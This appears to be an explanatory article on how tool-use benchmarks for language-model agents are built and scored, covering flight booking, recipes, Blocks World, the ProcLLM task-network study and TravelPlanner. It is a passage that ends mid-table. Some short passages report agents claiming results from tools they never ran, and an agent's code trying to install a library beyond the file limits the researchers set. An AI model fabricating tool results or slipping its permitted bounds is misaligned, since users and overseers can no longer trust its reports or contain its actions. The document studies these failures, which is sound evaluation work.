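# Tool-use benchmarks for language-model agents: flight booking, recipe selection and Blocks World

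## What a tool-use benchmark consists of

A tool-use benchmark is a collection of tasks that test whether a language model can get things done through software. Each task includes a request, a set of functions the model may use, an environment those functions act on, and a rule for deciding whether the attempt succeeded. Researchers run a model on all the tasks and report the share it solved. The tasks range from repairing code to keeping a calendar. Flight booking, recipe selection and a tabletop puzzle called Blocks World together cover much of what tool use requires.

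### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer writes, "Book me the cheapest flight from Lisbon to Oslo on 14 May." A language model produces only text, so it cannot search an airline's database by itself. The benchmark gives it two tools. `search_flights` takes two cities and a date and returns a list of flights with prices and free seats. `book_flight` takes a flight number and a passenger's name and returns a confirmation. The tool specification is the text that describes the tools, their arguments and what they return. Under the Model Context Protocol (2024), a common standard for connecting models to software, each tool has a unique name, a description in ordinary language and a formal list of the arguments it expects.

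After reading the request and the specification, the model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments. The harness, the software around the model, extracts the call, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Suppose a search returns flights at €120, €145 and €210, and the cheapest has no seats left. The model writes a second call to book the €145 flight. When the harness runs this call, the database gains a reservation and loses a free seat. The state is everything in the environment that actions can change, which here means the rows of the database. Of the two calls, only the booking changed it. Finally, the model writes a message to the customer with no tool call, and the harness ends the run. The harness would also have ended the run if the model had used up its allowed steps.

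A language model working in such a loop is called an agent. It chooses an action, sees the result and continues until it stops or the harness stops it. Many papers call the harness a scaffold. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score always measures the model and the harness together. A flaw in the harness can therefore look like a failure of the model to anyone who sees only the score. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) used a harness that listed the tools' names and descriptions but left out their parameters. Models had to guess the parameters, and wrote `duration` where the function expected `duration_minutes`.

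### Four ways to score a run

A benchmark score can mislead even when every program involved works as intended. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two conditions that a benchmark should meet. Outcome validity means that a run passes the check if and only if the agent has done the task. Task validity means that the agent can do the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Of the ten popular agent benchmarks the paper examines, seven lack outcome validity and seven lack task validity.

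Final-state scoring compares the environment at the end of the run with the end state in the answer key, the benchmark authors' record of what should have happened. An agent may write that it has booked the flight to Oslo, as Anthropic notes of a similar case, but the score depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Searching twice or in an odd order does not lower the score.

Checking only the end state does not show how the agent reached it. An agent that booked without the customer's consent can leave the same database rows as one that asked first. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, therefore marks each step for progress towards a subgoal. The comparison also needs to be broad enough to catch damage elsewhere, but not so broad that harmless differences count as failures. Zhu and colleagues ask that the answer key contain every end state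 a successful run could reach, and that the check also cover things the agent should have left alone.

Both kinds of error occur in practice. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review the full records of 496 runs on four tool-calling benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). Some agents had failed because of punctuation or record fields that were irrelevant to the request. Another agent passed when it should have failed. A customer of an online shop asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the database was expected to stay unchanged, and an agent can pass any task of this kind by doing nothing.

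Other tasks produce an answer or a plan, which a program can check directly. The program may apply rules to the submission. For a plan of moves, it carries out each move from the initial position, rejects the plan at the first illegal move, and checks whether the final position meets the goal. Any valid plan passes, including one that the benchmark's designers didn't anticipate. Comparing an answer with a stored text is cruder. Requiring identical text rejects correct answers that are worded differently, while searching the reply for the right words can accept "not €145" or a reply that lists every price in the database. Anthropic describes a check that rejected 96.12 because the answer key had 96.124991…. This was one of several faults in CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, on which Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. After repairs to the benchmark, and with a less restrictive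 harness, it scored 95%.

The error can be just as large in the model's favour. In the simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks that Gurram studied, many stored references described the job ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") instead of giving the answer. A rule that looked for a few words of the reference passed Gemini-2.0-Flash on 63.4% of 306 runs. A stricter program that checked the tools called, the arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer passed it on 5.6% of the same runs. Gemini-2.0-Flash had rarely executed a tool. Across 13 agents, the share of runs that reported results from tools the agent had never run ranged from 0 to 42.5%. The harness was again largely the cause, because it accepted a tool call and a final answer in one output and then closed the run without executing the call.

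*Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) argues that checking only the final answer rates two agents as equal however differently they reached it. A benchmark can address this by scoring the sequence of tool calls. In *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) check whether an agent chose the right tools, gave them the right arguments and called them in the required order.

Such a check shows where a run went wrong, but it requires the agent to follow the route the designers had in mind. Anthropic found tests of this kind too brittle because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not foresee, and Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a rigid sequence on complex tasks. The stored sequence may also be wrong. In 360 of the 945 tasks that Gurram could verify, it contradicted the request the agent had received.

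The remaining method is to have another model judge the run. A typical prompt, from *AJ-Bench* (2026), gives the judging model the instruction and the record of the run, tells it to be neutral and look for errors, and requests an explanation followed by a verdict of true or false. A judge can accept unexpected routes and unusual wording, and it can assess matters such as courtesy that no database records. It can also pass an agent that only sounds successful, and its verdicts vary. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench, a benchmark of 95 tasks with a model as judge, 23 times with the same agent, and the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Part of that spread comes from differences between the agent's own runs, but the judging software also generated a new list of criteria for every task each time.

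Human annotations are an imperfect standard for evaluating judges. Gurram compared 17 combinations of judge and prompt with the majority view of three human annotators. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. But the annotators had only the uninformative references to work from. They disagreed with the stricter program on 18 runs. The recomputed tool results supported the program in 16 of those, and the other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

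Programs and judges both make grading mistakes. In the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues, experts overturned 9.8% and 20.0% of verdicts on the two benchmarks that rely mainly on programs, and 13.5% and 30.5% on the two that rely on judges. It is sensible to let a program decide whether the required change happened and to use a judge only for what a program cannot test. The same team built a benchmark this way, and its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases. This result supports the design but does not prove it better than those of the other four benchmarks, because the tasks were different.

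### Flights, recipes and blocks

Flight booking tests whether an agent can search, satisfy constraints and follow rules. The agent has to turn a loose request into exact cities and dates, compare the results, respect a budget or departure time, and sometimes apply an airline's conditions on changes and refunds. The tools enforce some of these limits by returning an error, but others appear only in a written policy, which the agent has to follow without any such check. Benchmarks usually supply a fixed database of flights, because the cheapest fare on a live website would change from day to day. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of 46 tasks in the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks.

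Recipe selection tests filtering and matching. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) devised a version in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* that gives the agent a list of ingredients and asks it to name a dish that someone could make from them. The agent can easily find dishes that use a given ingredient, but it must then look up everything else each dish needs and discard any dish that requires something not on the list. Given eggs, flour, milk and onions, for example, it could choose pancakes but not a cheese omelette, because the list has no cheese. The dish doesn't have to use every ingredient. The matching is tedious by hand but takes only a few lines of code, so the task also tests whether an agent thinks to write a program.

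Blocks World tests the ordering of actions whose effects depend on earlier ones. Several blocks stand on a table, some on top of others, and a single hand must rearrange them into a given pattern. A block is clear when nothing lies on it and the hand is not holding it. The hand holds at most one block. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2023), in *PlanBench*, give the rules in plain English, and they come down to four actions:

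| Action | Allowed when | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |

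A puzzle from the early 1970s shows why order matters. Block C lies on A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. An agent that starts with "A on B" moves C to the table and stacks A on B, but then it has to take A off again before it can move B onto C. An agent that starts with "B on C" buries A under two blocks. The solution takes six actions: unstack C from A, put C down, pick up B, stack B on C, pick up A, and stack A on B. The agent has to consider both halves of the goal before completing either.

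The rules of Blocks World are few, fixed and complete. *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (2024) contrasts this with TravelPlanner, a trip-planning benchmark in which the agent must infer the constraints from each new request. A failure in Blocks World is therefore easier to interpret, because the agent was given every rule.

### Success rates, repeated runs and error bars

The success rate is the share of tasks solved. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent may solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Careful testers therefore run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, its rate on that task is *c*/*n*, and the benchmark's success rate is the average of these rates over all tasks.

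Two further measures describe what happens over *k* attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them succeeds. It suits work where someone can try several solutions and keep the one that functions, such as code with reliable tests. Pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced, is the chance that all *k* succeed, and it suits an airline's service desk, where every customer expects a correct result. The estimates from *n* runs are

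$$\text{pass@}k = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{tasks}}\left[\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*. Take one task with 3 successes in 4 runs. Four runs make six possible pairs. Three of the pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 = 3/6 = 0.5. No pair consists of two failures, because there was only one failure, so pass@2 = 1 − 0/6 = 1. With *k* = 1 both measures equal the ordinary success rate, here 0.75, and as *k* grows they move apart.

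Pass^k can also differ between agents with the same success rate. On a benchmark with two tasks, agent A might always solve the first and never the second, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving each. Both have a success rate of 50%, but pass^2 is 0.5 for agent A and 0.25 for agent B. Agent A is easier to work with because its owner can learn which tasks not to give it.

Finally, there is the luck of a small sample. Many of these benchmarks have only a few dozen tasks, and the textbook error bar does badly there: Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that with fewer than a few hundred tasks it usually comes out far too narrow. An agent that solves 0 of 20 tasks would get an error bar of zero width, as if its failure on all future tasks were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true success rate that the observed result does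 not make implausible, and for an observed rate *p* on *n* tasks its 95% limits are

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

For 5 tasks solved out of 20, *p* is 25% and the interval runs from about 11% to 47%. For 0 out of 20, it runs from 0 to 16%. Hsiao and colleagues put Wilson intervals on their Blocks World results, and their recipe test has exactly 20 problems, so intervals on its scores would be roughly this wide. The interval accounts only for chance, not for errors in the answer key. Repeating runs does not substitute for adding tasks. Five runs on each of 20 tasks do not give 100 independent results, because an agent that misreads a task once will probably misread it again.

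## Flights, recipes and blocks in an environment made of text files

Hsiao and colleagues ran all three kinds of task in one harness, called ProcLLM, in which the agent reads a request from one text file and writes its answer to another. To test whether a written procedure raises the success rate, they ran the same models with and without one. GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025, found a correct outbound flight for none of 43 travel requests without the procedure and for 81% of them with it.

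A jump of that size could mean that the procedure supplied planning the model lacked, or that it helped the model past an obstacle the harness had created. Both explanations are partly true, and much of the evidence comes from the prompts and files in the researchers' appendices.

### Seven files and four actions

| File | Contents | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| `problem_specification.txt` | The rules of the task and the required form of the answer, the same for every problem of one kind | The researchers |
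| `request.txt` | A single problem, such as a trip or a list of ingredients | A program, before the run |
| `tools_specification.txt` | How to import and call the lookup functions | The researchers |
| `notes.txt` | Whatever the agent wants to keep; empty at the start | The agent |
| `solver.py` | A Python program | The agent |
| `output.txt` | What `solver.py` printed when it last ran | The harness |
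| `answer.txt` | The final answer; empty at the start | The agent |

The agent has four actions. *Read* displays a file, *write* replaces a file's contents, and *append* adds text to the end of it. *Verify* requests a check on whether the current task is finished. At each step the model writes a short JSON object (text with labelled fields) containing an observation about progress, a thought about what to do next, and one action with its arguments. If the text is not valid JSON, the harness returns an error. A run ends when no tasks remain or after 100 steps.

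To use a tool such as flight search, the agent has to write a Python program in `solver.py` that calls it, because none of the four actions does so directly. The harness runs the program after every change and returns whatever it prints. Hsiao and colleagues preferred this to the usual lists of callable functions because a program can put a tool call inside a loop or filter the results. It also gave the agent more freedom than they had planned, because their list of permitted files applied to the read and write actions but not to the code. In one run, the agent tried to install a missing Python library from inside the program. They advise anyone who repeats the work to isolate the environment carefully, since restrictions in a prompt or a procedure are not a sufficient safeguard.

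The environment's state consists of its files. To book a flight, the agent only writes a flight number into `answer.txt`, and the flight database doesn't change. In Blocks World, `request.txt` describes the blocks in sentences, and their arrangement doesn't change while the agent works. `solver.py` and the lookup functions exist only for travel and recipes, so the agent has to work out the whole Blocks World plan as text.

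What makes ProcLLM unusual is how little the model sees. The harness builds a new prompt at every step from the general instructions, the complete notes, the model's own last response, the names of the last ten commands, the output of the last command only, and the current task. The contents of a file are therefore visible for one step after the agent reads it. Anything the agent doesn't copy into the notes is lost, unless the model happens to repeat it in its next response, which buys one more step. (The paper's one-line definition of *read* has it copying the file into the notes. The pseudocode and the printed prompts do not work that way, and neither do the failures that the researchers observed.)

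Most agents have far more information available when they choose an action. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the convention, in which the prompt contains the whole accumulated history, relevant or not, and keeps growing. Other designs also keep their state in files but don't go as far as ProcLLM. *InfiAgent* (2026) builds each prompt from a snapshot of the workspace and a buffer of about ten recent actions, and it updates the stored plans and progress markers at fixed intervals. The buffer and the regular updates give the agent a backup if it forgets to write something down, whereas a ProcLLM agent can't do anything without taking notes.

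### From Detroit to San Diego

The written procedure is a task network, which splits a task into ordered subtasks and gives each a completion condition. Researchers in automated planning have used such networks for nearly 50 years, usually calling them hierarchical task networks. The travel network begins with the task "process user request" and splits it into four subtasks: take notes on the trip, choose a departing flight, choose a returning flight, and choose an accommodation. Some of these have subtasks of their own. The harness puts one task at a time into the prompt, along with its completion condition.

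One of the printed prompts comes from the middle of a run. The traveller wants to go alone from Detroit to San Diego on 5 March 2022, return on 7 March, and spend at most $3,000. The agent's notes already contain the problem specification, which requires an answer consisting of two flight numbers and the name of an accommodation. The agent has called *verify*, read `request.txt`, appended the cities, dates and budget to its notes, and called *verify* again. The next task in the network is to choose a departing flight, and its first subtask is to understand the flights tool. The agent has read `tools_specification.txt` and noted that the search function takes a departure city, a destination city and a date. After another *verify*, choosing the flight becomes the current task. Its condition is that the notes contain the number and cost of a flight that fits the request.

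The agent's notes list the function's arguments but not how to import it, so the agent opens `solver.py` and rereads the tools specification before writing a few lines of code that search for flights on 5 March. The harness runs the code, which returns one flight, F3528556, costing $720 and departing at 08:33. The agent then reads `output.txt`, with a stated plan to append the flight number and cost to the notes. This read is unnecessary because the same output is already in the prompt, and it uses one of the agent's 100 steps. Once the details are in the notes, a successful *verify* moves the agent on to the return flight.

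A language model performs the *verify* step. It receives only the condition and the files listed for that condition. If its reply contains the phrase "PASS: TRUE", the harness moves on to the next task. Hsiao and colleagues also use the word "verify" in their formal account for an ideal function that recognises every finished state, but the model can be wrong. If it is too lenient, an unsuitable flight stays in the notes and the agent builds on it. If it is too strict, the agent keeps working on a finished task until the steps run out. Either mistake can lower the score, but neither can make a wrong answer pass, because the score comes from simulators and test functions that the researchers wrote to check the agent's answer.

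For the comparison runs, the researchers removed the network and left a single task, whose condition describes the finished answer. They kept the files, actions and general prompt the same. The prompt therefore still repeatedly told the agent to take notes, but completing the task did not depend on doing so.

### The travel requests

The 43 requests come from TravelPlanner. Hsiao and colleagues kept only trips to a single city and reduced the task to choosing an outbound flight, a return flight and an accommodation, in that order. The rates below are cumulative, so a run counts in the last column only if all three choices were correct.

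| Agent | Outbound flight | Both flights | Flights and accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70b, no network | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron-70b, human-written network | 53.5% | 41.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-oss-120b, no network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-oss-120b, human-written network | 81.4% | 60.5% | 39.5% |

Chance does not explain these differences. With the network, GPT-oss-120b completed 17 of the 43 requests (95% Wilson interval 26% to 54%). The interval for 0 of 43 is 0% to 8%.

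The counts also show where runs failed once the agent had a network. GPT-oss-120b found a correct outbound flight in 35 runs, a correct return flight in 26 of those, and a correct accommodation in 17. Nemotron-70b, a smaller model from Nvidia, found a correct outbound flight in 23 runs and a correct return flight in 18 of those, but a correct accommodation in only five. The specification includes an instruction to use accommodation names even if they don't seem to match the city searched. This mismatch may have caused some of the failures, although the published results don't establish whether it did. Even when given the procedure, the better of the two agents failed on three out of five requests, on a version of the benchmark that the researchers had simplified to make it manageable for the agents.

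### The ingredient lists

For the recipe task the researchers had GPT-4 generate a database of dishes and their ingredients. To make a problem, a program picks a dish at random, takes its ingredients and adds some others, so every problem has at least one solution. The agent can call two functions. One returns the dishes that use a given ingredient, and the other returns all the ingredients of a given dish. One of the requests lists chicken breast, tomatoes, soy sauce, sesame oil, garlic and ginger. Once the agent has imported the functions, a program like this would answer it:

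```python
have = {"Chicken Breast", "Tomatoes", "Soy Sauce",
        "Sesame Oil", "Garlic", "Ginger"}
for item in have:
    for dish in get_dish_from_ingredient(item):
        if set(get_ingredient_from_dish(dish)) <= have:
            print(dish)
```

The test accepts any dish that meets the `<=` condition, not just the one used to create the problem.

GPT-oss-120b solved none of the 20 problems without a network and 25% with one. Hsiao and colleagues then tried Nemotron-70b, which they describe as fine-tuned for coding. It averaged 50% without a network and 80% with one.

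With only 20 problems, chance could explain some of these differences. Assuming one run per problem, Nemotron's rates correspond to 10 and 16 problems solved. If the network made no difference, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the larger model's gap of 0 against 5 about one time in twenty. Like the travel results, the recipe results favor the network, but on their own they would be weak evidence for it. There is much stronger evidence of a difference between the two models, because without a network the smaller one solved half of the problems and the larger one solved none.

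### The block problems

The block problems are adapted from PlanBench, whose problems have three to five blocks and whose prompt includes a solved example. Hsiao and colleagues used up to nine blocks and left out the solved example. Their specification includes a four-line sample plan, in which a hand takes the blue block off the red one, puts it down, picks up the red one and stacks it on the green one. The sample has no starting position or goal, so it shows an agent the format of a plan but not how to work one out.

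Problems vary in the number of blocks and the height of the tower to build. In one of the largest, with nine blocks and a tower of six, seven blocks start in a single stack. From the bottom up, they are blue, gray, red, orange, yellow, black and cyan. Purple and green start on the table. The goal, also from the bottom up, is gray, orange, blue, black, yellow, red. The blue block has to end up above the gray block that now rests on it, so the whole stack must be taken apart before the tower can be started. This takes six unstack actions, each followed by putting the block down. Building the tower then takes five pick-ups and five stacks, for a total of 22 actions. The three remaining blocks can end up anywhere.

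Success fell as the number of blocks rose. On the hardest problems, GPT-oss-120b succeeded about 70% of the time with a human-written network, compared with less than 5% without one. The smaller GPT-oss-20b with a network did significantly better than GPT-oss-120b without one, and often came close to GPT-oss-120b with one.

Hsiao and colleagues present this as evidence that a procedure can make up for a model's smaller size. The comparison would be more persuasive if the larger model had seriously attempted the problems.

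### How the larger model came to score zero

In many of its runs without a network, GPT-oss-120b never started planning. It alternated between reading `request.txt` and `problem_specification.txt` until it ran out of steps. Other models, including Nemotron, read a file, appended its contents to the notes and moved on.

Each step of this loop looks reasonable given what the harness displays. After the model reads the request, the prompt contains the request but not the rules. When the model opens the specification, the rules replace the request. Because the model has added nothing to the notes, two more steps bring it back to almost the same prompt, and it makes almost the same choice. Only the list of recent commands changes, and it would soon have consisted of the same two reads repeated. That list was in the prompt, so the model had evidence of the loop but did not act on it.

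*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) reports that agents frequently fall into loops of this sort, repeating one incorrect action, and it tests agents in situations where they have already done so three or six times. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), the success rate fell as the share of trials with repeated action sequences rose (a correlation of −0.69). Random errors in the agent's observations were associated with fewer loops. These are correlations, but they fit the explanation above, since an agent whose observations vary is less likely to keep making the same choice.

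Hsiao and colleagues could alleviate the problem on tasks such as Blocks World with a small addition to the goal. The agent had to solve the request and also have notes on the request and the specification. They doubt that this would work for tasks with many goals, and they report no success rates for it. An agent with the longer goal and no network would have been the most informative comparison in the study, because it would have shown how much of the improvement on Blocks World came from the procedure and how much from a reminder to write things down.

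On recipes, GPT-oss-120b failed in a different way. Its runs without a network were short, and every answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that the model answered the request directly and never called the functions. They regard this as a superficial shortcut, which it is for an agent that has tools, but the wording of the problem specification encourages it. The task is to give a valid recipe from the listed ingredients, any recipe that those ingredients can make counts as valid, and there is no mention of a database. The agent learns of the lookup functions only if it opens the tools specification. A recipe that would work in a kitchen could presumably still be marked wrong, because a program can check only the dishes whose ingredients it can look up.

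The two zeros therefore record different events. *When Agents Fail* (2026), which compares models and harnesses on six benchmarks, distinguishes failing a task from failing to complete a run properly. GPT-oss-120b had a 0% success rate on both travel and recipes, but on travel it typically reached the step limit without finishing, while on recipes it finished promptly with wrong answers. *Mingbird* (2026) found the same ambiguity in zero scores when testing small open models. Three existing harnesses running a two-billion-parameter model produced 54 results, of which 31 were exactly zero. All but one of the 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the agents had ninety. In most of the runs that scored zero, the agent had not attempted the work, which only the record of the process could show.

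GPT-oss-120b can solve some airline tasks, despite its zero on the travel requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports its results on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations. At its highest reasoning setting, the model solved 49.2% of the airline tasks and 67.8% of the retail tasks. At its lowest setting, it solved 42.6% and 49.4%. The tasks are different, so these rates don't predict its score on the 43 trips. The working conditions also differed. OpenAI trained the model to call functions declared in OpenAI's own message format, and describes that format as critical to the model's best performance. ProcLLM instead required a JSON object with an observation, a thought and a file operation, and hid everything but the last result.

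The zeros still reflect two failures that would cause serious problems in real use. A capable agent should notice that it has read the same two files a dozen times, and one with access to a database should find out what is in it. But the zeros don't show that the model is unable to choose a flight or match ingredients to a dish. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for reading the logs as well as the scores, which is how Hsiao and colleagues discovered the loop.

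### What the task networks contributed

The study's best evidence that a network does more than prompt an agent to write things down comes from Nemotron-70b. Without any procedure, the model took notes but found a correct outbound flight for only one of the 43 travel requests. With the network, it found one for 23 of them.

The researchers' own explanation starts from the number of steps. Write $C_i$ for the prompt at step $i$ and $a_i$ for the action the model chooses. The probability that the model produces a particular sequence of $H$ actions is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

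$$P(a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{H-1}) = \prod_{i=0}^{H-1} P(a_i \mid C_i)$$

Small improvements at each step add up quickly. A model that takes the right action 95% of the time gets through 20 steps without an error in about 36% of runs. At 99% it does so in about 82%. The idea is that a prompt about one small subtask makes the right action more likely than a prompt about the whole trip. If $\kappa_0, \ldots, \kappa_{n-1}$ are the subtasks, splitting the task helps when

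$$P(\text{full task}) < \prod_{j=0}^{n-1} P(\kappa_j)$$

This is a reason to expect an improvement, but it doesn't predict how large the improvement will be. Real agents can recover from mistakes and reach the goal by more than one sequence. The argument also assumes that success on a subtask depends only on whether its preconditions hold, whatever happened earlier. Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that whether this assumption holds depends on the verifier and on how strict the preconditions are. Their networks specify no preconditions, so the assumption depends entirely on a language model's judgement that the previous subtask is finished.

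Blocks World is a hard case for that assumption, as the three-block puzzle with A, B and C illustrates. The human-written network avoids the difficulty by including the subtask "unstack all blocks". Once every block is on the table, the agent only has to build the tower from the bottom up, and no step undoes an earlier one. This method solves every Blocks World problem, though sometimes with more moves than necessary. In one printed plan, the agent puts the blue block on the table and immediately picks it up again. The simulator accepts such plans. The improvement on Blocks World thus came partly from a method the researchers supplied, which the agent had to apply correctly to up to nine blocks.

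The recipe network contains nothing comparable. Its subtasks are to take notes on the request and the specification and to understand the tools, including the import path that the agent on the Detroit trip did not write down. The agent must still work out how to match dishes to ingredients and write the program itself. The network helps most if the agent can do this, which may be why GPT-oss-120b reached only 25% with it while Nemotron reached 80%.

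The networks also changed how long the runs took. Each step tended to take longer, but the agents needed fewer steps on travel, Blocks World and a fourth task, moving units around a map. Recipes were the exception, because agents without a network could finish quickly by giving a wrong answer straight away. On Blocks World, GPT-oss-20b with a network could be faster and more successful than GPT-oss-120b without one.

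### Procedures written by models

Writing a network by hand takes effort and knowledge of the task, so the researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Pro write one for Blocks World and one for the unit task. The prompt contained the problem specification, the agent's four actions, two sample entries from a network, and a warning that the agent sees only its last result and must take notes often. In Gemini's Blocks World network, the agent takes notes on the rules and the request, clears the misplaced blocks, builds the goal stacks and copies the plan into the answer file. This is close to the human strategy but slightly more efficient, because it leaves correctly placed blocks alone.

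Agents with model-written networks did better than agents with none. Their results varied relative to agents with human-written networks, and Hsiao and colleagues judge the model-written networks to be generally less specific. No model-written network covered travel or recipes, so the study does not test whether a model can write a useful procedure for a task with tools. The agents also used networks written by a different model, so the result does not show that an agent can improve by writing its own procedure.

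Later work has tested that directly, on newer models and in harnesses where the agent does not depend on a notes file. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of "skills", which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can open when it needs them. Over 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness, skills that people had written raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. All 18 combinations improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. The researchers rejected any skill that contained a solution to the specific task. The gains are substantial but much smaller than the jump from 0% to 81% on outbound flights. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a smaller gain is what one would expect if part of that jump came from removing an obstacle peculiar to ProcLLM.

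When Li and colleagues had three of the agents write their own skills before attempting the tasks, all three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. The run records suggested several causes. Some agents never opened the folders they had written, some put so much effort into writing skills that they had too little left for the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

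Models can do better when they can test what they write. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly revised skills after studying records of runs that used them, while a separate reviewer rejected changes that made no real difference. The revising agent ran on the same model as the agent doing the tasks, GPT-6 Luna. On 83 SkillsBench tasks, the revised skills reached a pass rate of 60.7%, against 56.4% for the human-written ones. By contrast, Gemini wrote its network for Blocks World in one attempt, from a description of the task, without seeing an agent try to follow it.

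## Planning a trip under constraints: TravelPlanner

The 43 travel requests in the ProcLLM study come from *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a larger and harder benchmark in which an agent has to plan every day of a trip. It contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days within the United States. Published scores range from zero to almost 99%. Models have improved since 2024, but much of that range comes from differences in what the systems had to do.

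### The request, the tools and the itinerary

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reprints one hard request, in which two people want to leave Albuquerque on 8 March 2022 and spend seven days visiting three cities in Texas on a budget of $5,000. They want lodgings that allow smoking, and they would prefer to avoid shared rooms and flights. The request doesn't name the cities, so the agent has to choose three that it can connect by road.

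Easy requests involve one traveller and a budget. Medium requests have two to eight travellers and one further requirement about cuisine, room type or a house rule such as "no pets". Hard requests have three further requirements, which can include a ban on flying or on driving oneself. The longer trips cover two or three cities.

| Tool | What the agent gives it | What it returns | Records |
|---|---|---|---|
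| CitySearch | A state | Its cities | 312 |
| FlightSearch | Two cities and a date | Flights, with times and prices | 3,827,361 |
| DistanceMatrix | Two cities and a mode (own car or taxi) | Distance, time and cost | 17,603 |
| RestaurantSearch | A city | Restaurants, with average cost and cuisines | 9,552 |
| AttractionSearch | A city | Attractions | 5,303 |
| AccommodationSearch | A city | Lodgings, with price, house rules and minimum stay | 5,064 |
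| NotebookWrite | A short label | Nothing new; it saves the last search result | – |

All the searches run on a fixed local database that is partly artificial. The flights date from March 2022, but the researchers calculated each price by multiplying the distance by a random factor. They took restaurants and lodgings from public lists and assigned them to cities at random. The sample itinerary, for example, lists an "Affordable Spacious Refurbished Room in Bushwick!" in Charlotte. Because of these random assignments, the ProcLLM specification includes an instruction to use accommodation names even if they don't seem to match the city, and a model can't answer from memorized facts about real hotels.

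The notebook matters as much as the notes did in ProcLLM, because the model call that writes the plan receives only what the agent has saved there. The run ends after 30 steps, or earlier if the agent fails three times in a row or keeps repeating an action. The finished itinerary lists each day's city, transport, three meals, attractions and lodging.

Xie and colleagues call this the two-stage mode, because the agent first gathers information and then plans. In their sole-planning mode, they take the destination cities from a human-written plan and put the relevant flights, restaurants and lodgings into the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to search for information or choose cities.

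### Thirteen rules, all of which must hold

Twenty graduate students wrote the reference plans, one for each request, taking about 12 minutes per plan on average. The researchers then reset each budget using the cost of that plan, since their original budgets might have been too generous. Every request therefore has at least one solution, but possibly not many. The scoring program applies rules to the agent's itinerary and does not compare it with the reference plan.

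Eight of the rules are "commonsense constraints", which the traveller does not state:

- every item in the plan exists in the database;
- nothing essential is missing;
- each day's activities are in that day's city;
- the route between cities is reasonable;
- no restaurant appears twice;
- no attraction appears twice;
- the means of transport do not conflict, as they would if the travellers both flew and drove their own car;
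- each stay is at least as long as the lodging's minimum.

The other five are "hard constraints": budget, house rule, room type, cuisine and transport. Only those that the traveller asked for count.

The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent produces any plan within the step limit. For each of the two groups of constraints there are then two pass rates. Let $P$ be the set of plans and $C_p$ the constraints in the group that apply to plan $p$. The per-constraint rate, which the paper calls micro, pools all the individual checks. The all-constraint rate, or macro, counts only plans with no violation in that group:

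$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}[p \text{ meets every } c \in C_p]}{|P|}$$

The final pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint in both groups.

Consider an invented request. Two people want to travel from Denver to Tucson from 10 to 12 March for at most $1,400. They want a whole apartment that allows pets, and some Mexican food. The agent submits this plan, with flight and meal prices per person:

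| | 10 March | 11 March | 12 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | Denver to Tucson | Tucson | Tucson to Denver |
| Flight | Arrives 08:10, $190 | – | Leaves 20:45, $170 |
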